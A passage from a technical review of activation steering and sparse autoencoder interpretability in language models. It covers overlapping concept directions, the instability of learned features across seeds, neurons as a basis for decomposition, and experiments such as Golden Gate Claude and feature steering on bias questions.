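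The problem may not appear on ordinary text. Suppose the unit does not respond to inputs below 0.5. A normal amount of d₁, say 1, contributes only 0.3 to the unit's input and has no effect, but the edit contributes 1.5, which is enough to activate it. A model can therefore work well with overlapping components at normal strengths and still produce side effects under steering.

With two components, adding 5(d₁ − 0.3 d₂) instead leaves the measurement along d₂ unchanged and raises the one along d₁ by 4.55. The vector s in the last-layer theorem serves the same purpose. But if the other components span the whole space, as they can in a dictionary with more components than dimensions, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so any nonzero edit changes the measurement along at least one of them.

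Duan looked for signs of this by trying to predict, before steering, the side effects of 300 SAE features in each of four models. In GPT-2-small, the best predictor was how crowded the dictionary was around a feature. Different properties were better predictors in the other three models, so overlap is probably not the only cause of side effects.

### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that starts from overlap between concept directions. The theory keeps the assumption that every concept has a fixed direction but drops the requirement that separable concepts be orthogonal, since three independent concepts can't all be at right angles in two dimensions.

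The ideal steering vector for a text, called its *axis*, is the difference between the text's representation and that of a fluent text that expresses the target concept. The axis is the sum of several concepts' contributions, so the parts of those contributions perpendicular to the axis must cancel. For example, the axis (2, 0) could be the sum of (1, 1), for the target concept, and (1, −1), for another concept that keeps the text coherent.

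A steering vector built from many texts will usually miss the axis of any particular text. In the example, take two vectors that miss it by the same angle:

(2, 0.5) = 1.25 × (1, 1) + 0.75 × (1, −1)

(2, −0.5) = 0.75 × (1, 1) + 1.25 × (1, −1)

The upper vector favours the target and the lower one favours the other concept. In more dimensions, Gao and colleagues summarise the sideways deviations in a plane perpendicular to the axis and divide that plane into sectors that help or hinder the target. The axis and plane can be pictured as a cylinder around each text. Gao and colleagues prove that the size of the deviation can be predicted from the axis and the steering vector, but its sector cannot, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis.

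In tests on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat, removing the sideways part of a steering vector kept the output coherent at higher strengths, but the concept took more strength to appear. If similar axes meant similar sectors, the concept should appear at similar strengths in two texts with similar axes. Across pairs of texts, however, the correlation was close to zero (−0.034).

These results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. Let r be the direction in which the target's score rises fastest at h. A small sideways push p changes the score by r · p to first order, which is positive for half of all directions and negative for the opposite half. Since r depends on h, the helpful half differs between texts. The first-order formula therefore predicts favourable and unfavourable sectors whether or not overlapping concepts cause them. Noisy measurements would also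 give a correlation near zero. The theorems also concern an idealised space in which each point corresponds to one output, so they don't cover the layers that follow a real edit.

### Directions that detect and directions that write

Adding the weights of a probe to a representation can also change more than the concept the probe was trained to detect. Suppose that the first coordinate of h is truthfulness plus text length, and the second is text length alone. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers truthfulness by subtracting the length. But a true and a false text of the same length differ by a multiple of (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) would also lower the second coordinate, so later layers would receive a representation of a shorter text.

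*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* explains why the two vectors are different kinds of object. Doubling every first coordinate and halving the later weights on it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. The difference between true and false texts becomes (2, 0), but the equivalent probe becomes (0.5, −1). Adding this probe has the same effect as adding (0.25, −1) in the old coordinates. Adding the probe can therefore produce different edits in two models that behave identically. Turning a probe into a steering vector requires a choice of inner product, and the causal inner product supplies one at the last layer.

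Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how far apart probing and steering directions are in practice, using three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. They compared a continuous range of directions, from the mean difference between representations with and without the concept to a direction that corrects this difference for the variation within each group, as a good probe does. To make the comparison fair, they set the strength of each direction so that all disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

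The best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best probes in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction had an effect 27 to 56 per cent stronger than that of the mean difference itself, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched. A probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its weights will steer well.

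### Edits that leave the normal range

A decomposition describes the representations that ordinary texts produce. An edit may create a representation that no text would produce, particularly when researchers set a coefficient to many times its usual maximum. Training does not constrain how the language model or the autoencoder behaves on such a representation.

The circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found illustrates the problem at moderate strengths. With seven days spaced evenly around a circle, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 22 per cent as far from the centre as the days are, and the model never represents any day there. Park, Nief and colleagues mention recent work that steers along such curved surfaces to avoid side effects.

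Large edits can also weaken everything else in the representation. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a fixed length before each layer uses it. If h has length 10 and an edit adds an orthogonal vector of length 30, the result has length √(10² + 30²), or about 31.6. After rescaling, the original contents are 32 per cent as large as they would have been without the edit. Their coefficients in h′ are unchanged, so the decomposition does not show this reduction.

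### Structure that the model does not use

The components of h may also reflect regularities in the data that the model's computation does not use. Suppose two units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the next layer uses only their sum, which is |x|. The units' outputs are (x, 0) when x is positive and (0, −x) when it is negative. A sparse autoencoder would find the components (1, 0) and (0, 1). These reconstruct the outputs exactly with one active component per input, and the labels "positive" and "negative" fit them perfectly. But an edit from (3, 0) to (0, 3), or from "positive 3" to "negative 3", has no effect, because the model discards the sign.

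Such structure could be widespread. Text contains far more regularities than any model can use, and many of them remain in the model's representations simply because the representations are functions of the text. A dictionary may also divide the data differently from the model. For example, if representations lie along a curve, an autoencoder might cover it with 500 short segments even though later layers distinguish only 100 positions. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish *formation*, whether a concept is linearly readable from a representation, from *use*, whether later computation depends on it. A successful probe is evidence only of formation.

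Researchers can test whether the model uses a component by editing the component and observing the output. This catches components that the model ignores, such as the sign in the example. It is less helpful when a component is only close to one that the model uses, because nobody knows exactly what the ideal edit would have done.

Another reply is that a dictionary can be useful even if its components don't match those the model uses. A researcher with separate components for "red square" and "red circle" can still study redness by combining their effects. But to steer with the dictionary, the researcher must know which components to combine, and must edit them together.

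Training the autoencoder to preserve the model's output may well produce better components for steering. But using this remedy means accepting the objection's main point, that a layer's representations don't contain enough information to determine which components the model computes with.

### Whether successful steering identifies a direction

If later layers ignore some directions, different steering vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this observation into an argument that behaviour alone can't reveal which direction represents a concept. Their proof takes one line. If J v₀ = 0, then

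J(v + v₀) = J v

To a first approximation, v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the logits for any v₀ in the null space of J, and there are infinitely many such v₀.

But J depends on the text, so the two vectors are equivalent on every text only if v₀ lies in the null space of every text's Jacobian, which is an unstated assumption of the proof. In the film-review example, d₂ is in the null space only for texts with a = 0. Even if each text's Jacobian responded to only 57 of 4,096 dimensions, 72 texts that used independent sets of directions would leave no shared null space.

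Venkatesh and Kurapath report figures this low for Llama-3.1-8B (57 a quarter of the way through the model, 59 halfway and 63 at three quarters), but they got them by recording representations for 200 prompts and counting the directions along which these varied appreciably, not from a Jacobian. Representations of 200 prompts can vary around their average along at most 199 directions, so at least 95 per cent of the dimensions would show no variation in any model of this width. An edit may still have a large effect along a direction in which the representations of ordinary prompts don't vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions that vary are the same as those in which an edit has an effect.

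Their main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and five traits, including formality and sentiment. They built each steering vector v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, added a random vector at right angles to it, and used classifiers to score the resulting texts. Adding the random vector changed the scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect.

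How surprising this is depends on the length of v, which the paper doesn't report. The added vectors had length one. If v had length 10, adding one of them would turn v by less than six degrees, so similar results would not be surprising.

A second test, in which the added vector was as long as v, counts against their conclusion. The added vectors moved the logits by 54 to 105 per cent as much as v itself had, whereas a vector in the null space would leave them unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this movement was 0.47 to 0.73 times the distance between the logits for v and those for a random vector of the same length. But two vectors of equal length at right angles are √2 times that length apart, so we would expect a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, if all directions affected the logits equally. Four of the five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.71 and 0.73. Those for Llama are lower,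 which may mean that v has more effect in that model than a random direction.

It is also unclear how much v changed the traits. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, but the effect sizes they report compare steered texts with other steered texts. If v barely changed a trait, almost any vector would appear equivalent to it. This matters for their most striking result, in which two sentiment vectors for Llama pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) but gave similar scores. One was a principal component, whose sign is arbitrary, so the opposition in itself means little. In a further test, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifier scores, but greater variance would normally reduce a difference measured in standard deviations.

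On any limited set of texts, some changes to a steering vector may have no visible effect, so successful steering doesn't prove that the vector is the direction the model uses to represent the concept. This matters more for interpreting the model than for controlling it. If all texts shared a large null space, steering would be easier, because errors in the vector that lay within that space would have no effect.

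## Whether learned decompositions meet the conditions

So far we have assumed that the decomposition is correct. SAEs trained on real models only partly meet the conditions for this, and researchers have measured how closely they meet them, mostly on small open models.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The simplest explanation for the error e would be that it consists of concepts the dictionary is too small to include. Suppose h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃, with the three directions at right angles, and the dictionary contains only d₁ and d₂. The error is then a₃d₃ = (h · d₃)d₃. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, so a linear regression from h to e would predict the error perfectly.

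In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) ran this regression on SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted it to 150,000 representations and tested it on 97,000 others, where it predicted 15 to 72 per cent of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. A linear probe predicted the size of the error better, accounting for 70 to 95 per cent of its variance. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

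Engels and colleagues use the term "nonlinear error" for the part of the error that the regression can't predict. In the middle layers, at a fixed number of active components, this part made up about the same share of the representation's variance at every dictionary size, while the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew. If nonlinear error consisted of missing concepts, larger dictionaries should have captured some of them. The encoder's simplicity isn't the main cause either. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best coefficients, the total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear part stayed almost the same.

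They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for the other, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These gaps are small, so the nonlinear part may still contain some ordinary components.

The model uses what the SAE leaves out. Omitting either part of the error raised the next-token loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. A small rise in loss can also mean a large loss of ability, because the last improvements in a model's predictions take by far the most computation. On this basis, Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing the residual stream at one layer with a leading SAE's reconstruction. The model then typically predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of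 the computation. The estimate is a rough extrapolation from scaling laws, made in a forum comment, and it concerns the SAEs of 2024.

Clamping avoids this damage by adding e back. But a concept that lies in e has no component in the dictionary, so nobody can use the dictionary to edit it.

### The same data with a different seed

If the data determined the components, two SAEs trained on the same data would learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model. Their SAEs had 32,768 components, were trained on the same text in the same order, and differed only in the random seed that sets the starting weights.

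Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs to maximise their average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. The figure was 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 components on the larger Llama 3 8B. The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as they compared more seeds. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

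Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have known about the first feature.

A cosine of 0.7 is a lenient standard for steering. A unit vector at that cosine to d is 0.7d plus a perpendicular part of length 0.71, so steering with it moves the representation about as far in another direction as along d. However, the similarities Paulo and Belrose measured fall into a high cluster and a low one, so many shared features match more closely than the threshold requires.

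Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual feature comes back. They trained 96 SAEs on the middle of GPT-2, each with 16,384 components, and looked for every feature of one SAE in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of them. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. The shares depend on the SAE's design:

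| Design | Active components per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on coefficients | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Penalty on coefficients | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| Fixed number of largest coefficients | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| Fixed number of largest coefficients | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Learned threshold for each component | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

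Within each design that keeps a fixed number of coefficients or penalises them, allowing more active components improved reconstruction but made the features less reproducible. This agrees with the uniqueness theorem, which favours sums of few components. But sparsity isn't the whole explanation, because the SAEs in the second and third rows explain the same share of the variance, and the one that uses almost three times as many components per token has more stable features.

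More training removes only some of the instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

Unstable features affect the model's predictions less than stable ones do. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen features from the reconstruction, taking four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often and less strongly. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable features also tend to respond to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appears in 39 per cent of their labels, compared with 11 per cent of the labels of stable features. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88 per cent accuracy. A researcher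 choosing a feature to steer with can therefore avoid many of the unstable ones. However, a feature with little effect at its usual strength might have a large effect at ten times that strength.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that some features fail to recur because different SAEs cover the same region of the space with different sets of directions. They tested this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 80 components that pointed in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of this dictionary is at most 3 and the uniqueness theorem does not cover sums of two or more components. SAEs trained on sums of eight components recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared in other SAEs only about a quarter of the time.

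In GPT-2, too, the space spanned by one SAE's unstable features closely approximates the space spanned by another's. But this space has far more dimensions than a plane: its effective number of dimensions is 59 to 65 per cent of the full number, compared with about 80 per cent for stable features. As Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, the artificial example shows that a shared region can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all of them.

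As a practical remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The method requires training several SAEs instead of one.

### Larger dictionaries split and merge features

The choice of dictionary size also affects which components an SAE finds. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text. If larger dictionaries only split features into finer ones, a researcher could choose a size based on the level of detail needed.

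In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that smaller dictionaries were incomplete as well as coarse. They compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 components, by adding features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If the smaller SAE already reconstructs d₁ correctly, adding a second component for d₁ makes the reconstruction 2d₁ and increases the error. Adding a component for something the smaller SAE missed reduces the error. Many features from the larger SAEs reduced the error, mostly those with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature of the smaller SAE.

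Other features of the larger SAEs each resembled several features of a smaller SAE, as if the larger SAE had merged them. Smith's example of coloured shapes predicts such mergers, because representing a blue square with one component is sparser than using two. To look for them, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the component vectors of the first. It decomposed an "Einstein" component into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If later layers respond to those parts separately, steering with "Einstein" will also make the model write more about Germany and science.

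However, a meta-SAE is open to the same doubts as any other SAE. It could find a sparse sum for the "Einstein" vector even if the model doesn't build the vector from those parts. The vectors for "Einstein" and "scientist" might overlap only because the two concepts have similar effects on the next word. Leask and colleagues conclude only that researchers should try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits their task.

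A related fault, called feature absorption, is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from Chanin and others, in which a dictionary has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". The word "lion" should activate both. But the SAE can use one component instead of two by including the "starts with L" direction in the "lion" vector, so the general feature stays inactive. Its label still looks right, because all the texts that activate it contain words starting with L. Someone would find the exceptions only by checking words that don't activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own SAEs, but they caution that the available test was designed for the residual stream, not the feedforward layers they studied.

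### Concepts that need several directions

Some concepts don't fit a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, for example, found the days of the week arranged in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can represent such a curved structure, or manifold. It can do so globally, with a small group of components that spans the whole space containing the curve, or locally, with many components that are each active on one stretch of it.

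The two ways require different edits. If the days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0), the components of a global representation might be the directions right, left, up and down. None of them stands for a day, and moving from one day to another means changing two or more coefficients together. Raising only the "up" coefficient to 1 moves Monday to (1, 1), which is outside the circle and in nearly the same direction as Tuesday.

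In a local representation, each day could have its own component. To turn Monday into Thursday, a researcher would then have to remove the Monday component as well as add the Thursday one. Adding Thursday, at about (−0.90, 0.43), to Monday, at (1, 0), gives (0.10, 0.43), which is less than half as far from the centre as the days are and lies in the direction midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. The researcher could not learn from the Thursday component's label, even a correct one, that the Monday component also has to be removed.

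Curved structures may also account for some of the differences between seeds. A circle has no preferred axes, so an SAE that represents it globally can use "right" and "up" or any rotation of them, and the random seed may determine which. Gerasimov and colleagues regard the work of Bhalla and colleagues as complementary to their own because several dictionaries can describe a multidimensional concept equally well. The group of components would then be reproducible even though its members are not, and an edit to the whole group would be better defined than an edit to one member.

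### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and others (2026) raised a more basic doubt about whether SAEs learn anything about the model at all. To test this, they froze parts of SAEs at their random starting values. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, report that these partly frozen SAEs performed about as well as fully trained ones at causal editing and at sparse probing, which uses a few features to predict whether a concept is present.

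A random dictionary can do well on sparse probing because the experimenter searches it for features that correlate with the concept being tested. Tens of thousands of random projections of h preserve much of the information in it, and some will happen to correlate with any given concept. Similarly, an edit that selects the most effective features from a large set may succeed because of the selection. The result therefore undermines these tests as evidence that training has found the model's own components, but it doesn't show that a trained dictionary is no better than a random one in other respects.

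Reproducibility is one such respect. In the study of GPT-2, about half of the features came back in nearly every run. Two random dictionaries would share practically no features at a cosine threshold of 0.7, because among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.14 with it. The representations must therefore contain structure that training recovers repeatedly.

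Gerasimov and colleagues also ran the reverse control, training ordinary SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed, but automatic labels for these features could still score well, so a good label score is poor evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. Stability is better evidence, but a stable feature may reflect structure that the model merely inherits from the text rather than structure it uses.

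### The model's own neurons

A feedforward layer already contains an additive decomposition that nobody has to learn. Each neuron multiplies a fixed output vector wᵢ by its activation aᵢ, and the layer adds the sum to the residual stream:

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Using the model's own neurons as the decomposition leaves no reconstruction error, and once the model is trained, the result does not depend on a random seed. The coefficients are numbers that the model computes. It is still unclear whether few neurons are active at a time and whether each has one meaning.

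Most researchers stopped using neurons as the units of decomposition because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the representation of more concepts than there are neurons, which would require a larger, learned dictionary. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity doesn't imply superposition. For example, if two concepts have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first neuron responds to both, even though there are only two concepts and two neurons.

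In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation from the start. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer contained almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons stood for broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than the combinations of unrelated concepts that superposition would predict.

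The essay estimates, as a working hypothesis, that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, since many neurons can either add or subtract their output vector. Cammarata notes that the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a text about a password-cracking tool and in a text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automatic label written from the activating texts doesn't mention the name. Neurons contributed two unrelated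 concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron could still serve different purposes at different times.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well short descriptions predict the activations of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description that gives only the general topic might pass it. In a harder test, the second model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and these predictions replaced the real values. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by ablating it.

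Sparsity is more contested. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero on each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. But the model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many small feedforward networks, and the experiment left untouched one further network that processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that including this network raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from 8 per cent to about 18 per cent.

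This pseudonymous group then measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The latter averages about 4,600 neurons in each of the model's 62 layers, more than 15 times the number of features that the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used at one layer, though the SAEs left a sizeable error.

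*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result, that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues used neurons to trace circuits, the sets of components responsible for a particular behaviour. A circuit has to account for only one behaviour, so it may involve few neurons even if the model needs thousands to predict a whole text well.

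If most neurons do have one main function, superposition doesn't make it necessary to learn a dictionary for the feedforward layers. The residual stream still has superposition. It has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it, so the neurons' output vectors must overlap, however clear each neuron's meaning is. Researchers therefore can't work out the neurons' activations from h alone, but they can record them as the model runs. The neurons account for only part of h, because attention also writes to the stream.

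A clear meaning for each neuron also doesn't mean that a concept can be edited in one place. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent something related to the fact. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), they report that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods.

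### Removing the same feature in many contexts

Reconstruction error, agreement between seeds and label quality are properties of a dictionary on ordinary text. A dictionary could score perfectly on all three and still contain a component like "praise" in the film-review example, whose effect reversed under negation. To detect such a component, researchers have to make the same edit in many contexts and compare the results.

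Hoang and colleagues tested three SAE designs in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. For every context in which a feature was active, they ran the reconstruction through the rest of the network with and without that feature and recorded the change in the logits. They then checked whether each feature changed the logits in a consistent direction across contexts. In all three designs, few features did.

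The effects depended on the kind of feature. Some features helped the model recall facts, such as the country a city belongs to, and their effects more often stayed within a small number of directions, though usually more than one. Others helped with operations on the prompt, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copying the next word. Their effects were mostly scattered, as one would expect if the word to copy is different each time. A label such as "copies what followed last time" could describe such a feature accurately in every context, but one couldn't use it to predict which word an edit will make more likely.

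## Editing one component across many prompts

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., May 2024) reported that turning up a single SAE feature could change what Claude 3 Sonnet wrote about. Templeton and colleagues tested features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for transit infrastructure. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) recounts that when asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model normally answered "Walk", but with the transit infrastructure feature clamped at five times its maximum, it answered "Walk across the bridge".

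Anthropic then let the public talk to a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version would recommend spending ten dollars to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024) quotes its recipe in which the cook pours melted chocolate over the bridge, and notes that the model seemed to have disappeared about 24 hours after release.

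These replies were persuasive because the edit worked on prompts unrelated to bridges, and in the direction its label suggested. But the edit was not selective. It made the model bring up a bridge toll when asked how to spend ten dollars, which few people asking that question would want.

Templeton and colleagues had also picked features with straightforward meanings, and they say these don't represent the whole dictionary. To check the labels, they had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 activations of each feature. Essentially all of the strongest activations of the bridge feature came from references to the bridge, while weaker ones also came from texts about similar bridges and tourist attractions. This check covers only what activates a feature, so it doesn't test how the feature affects the output.

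### Steering 29 features related to bias

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured steering's effects on a larger scale. Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues took 29 features related to social bias and political views from the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. They added each one at strengths from −20 to 20 while the model answered multiple-choice questions. Two sets of questions tested general and medical knowledge, and others tested social biases and opinions on abortion and immigration.

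For all 29 features, steering between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's knowledge. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. Ronge and colleagues object that this result only shows where the edits do no damage, and that a feature with no effect would pass the same test.

Some features had large effects within the safe range. Moving the feature labelled "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent. Steering with a feature for left-wing ideologies cut the share of anti-immigration answers from 25 per cent to almost zero.

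Other effects were harder to predict. The anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9 per cent. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent and its age bias score by 13 per cent, though one might expect awareness to reduce bias.

Anthropic explains that a feature's effect on the output need not match the texts that activate it. Turning up a feature with "bias" in its label could therefore produce more bias or less. The link between abortion and immigration may have a simpler cause. Opinions on the two tend to go together in training data, so an edit that makes the model write like an opponent of abortion could easily change its answers on immigration too.

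Two features gave more encouraging results. Turning up "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower the bias scores on all nine social dimensions tested. Setting the second to a strength of 5 reduced the age bias score by 17 per cent and the overall score by about 3 per cent, without reducing accuracy on the bias questions.

The smaller figures are uncertain because the researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers. They also edited every token of the prompt, including the question, so some changed answers may reflect a different reading of the question rather than a different opinion.

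If the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to its effects, researchers need another way to choose features for steering. In support of this, Ronge and colleagues cite a footnote in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where a linear estimate of a feature's influence on the output predicted the effects of ablating the feature much better than the strength of its activation did.

### Input features and output features

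Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose choosing features by directly testing their effects. They distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which mainly make particular words more likely in the text it writes. They score each feature for both roles.

Both scores start from a list of 20 tokens. Arad and colleagues treat the component dᵢ as a last-layer representation, apply the model's final normalisation and matrix to it, and take the tokens with the highest logits. This shortcut, known as the logit lens, skips the layers in between. For one feature of Gemma 2, the list consists of forms of the word "hair".

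The *input score* measures whether the feature responds to the tokens on its list. Arad and colleagues take up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and find the token in each that activates it most. The score is the fraction of these tokens that appear on the list.

The *output score* measures whether the feature makes the model produce the tokens on its list. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," once with the feature turned up and once without. Each time, Arad and colleagues find the listed token that the model ranks highest and calculate

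P = (1 − r/V) p

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the edit minus P without it. If turning up the feature makes "hair" the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

For example, the "hair" feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" with text about a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess. A feature in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no clear effect at low strengths, and at high strengths the model repeated the word "school", apparently because the edit acted like the word "primary" in the input.

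Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Most features had at least one score near zero, and the few that scored high on both steered less cleanly. For example, turning up a feature for "contact" made the model repeat "lenses", a word that often follows "contact".

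To test whether the output score helps in choosing features, Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 prompts, generated up to 20 tokens per prompt, and counted how many of those tokens were on the feature's list. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no such gain. Part of the gain came from discarding early-layer features, but selecting by output score also raised the average among late-layer features, from about 0.8 to the same range.

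This test is partly circular, because the same 20 tokens determine both the output score and the measure of success. Arad and colleagues therefore also used an outside benchmark that scores texts on whether they express a given concept, are fluent and follow instructions. The two- to threefold improvement they report compares their selected features with another group's published scores. When they reran the benchmark without selecting features, the scores were already higher than the published ones, and selection multiplied them by 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at another.

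Selecting features also removes concepts from the test, because the benchmark pairs each concept with one feature. Discarding a feature means giving up on steering its concept in that way. The higher average is useful to someone who can choose among many features, but someone who needs to control one particular behaviour may find that its only feature has been discarded.

### How often a feature pushes in one direction

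The output score comes from a single prompt. Hoang and colleagues, whose ablations in Gemma-2-2B revealed few features with consistent effects, used up to 64 contexts per feature. If ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction, the change in the logits in one context is

Δ = g(ĥ − aᵢdᵢ) − g(ĥ)

Dividing each Δ by its length leaves only its direction, v. With n contexts, their measure of consistency is the mean cosine between the directions in two different contexts:

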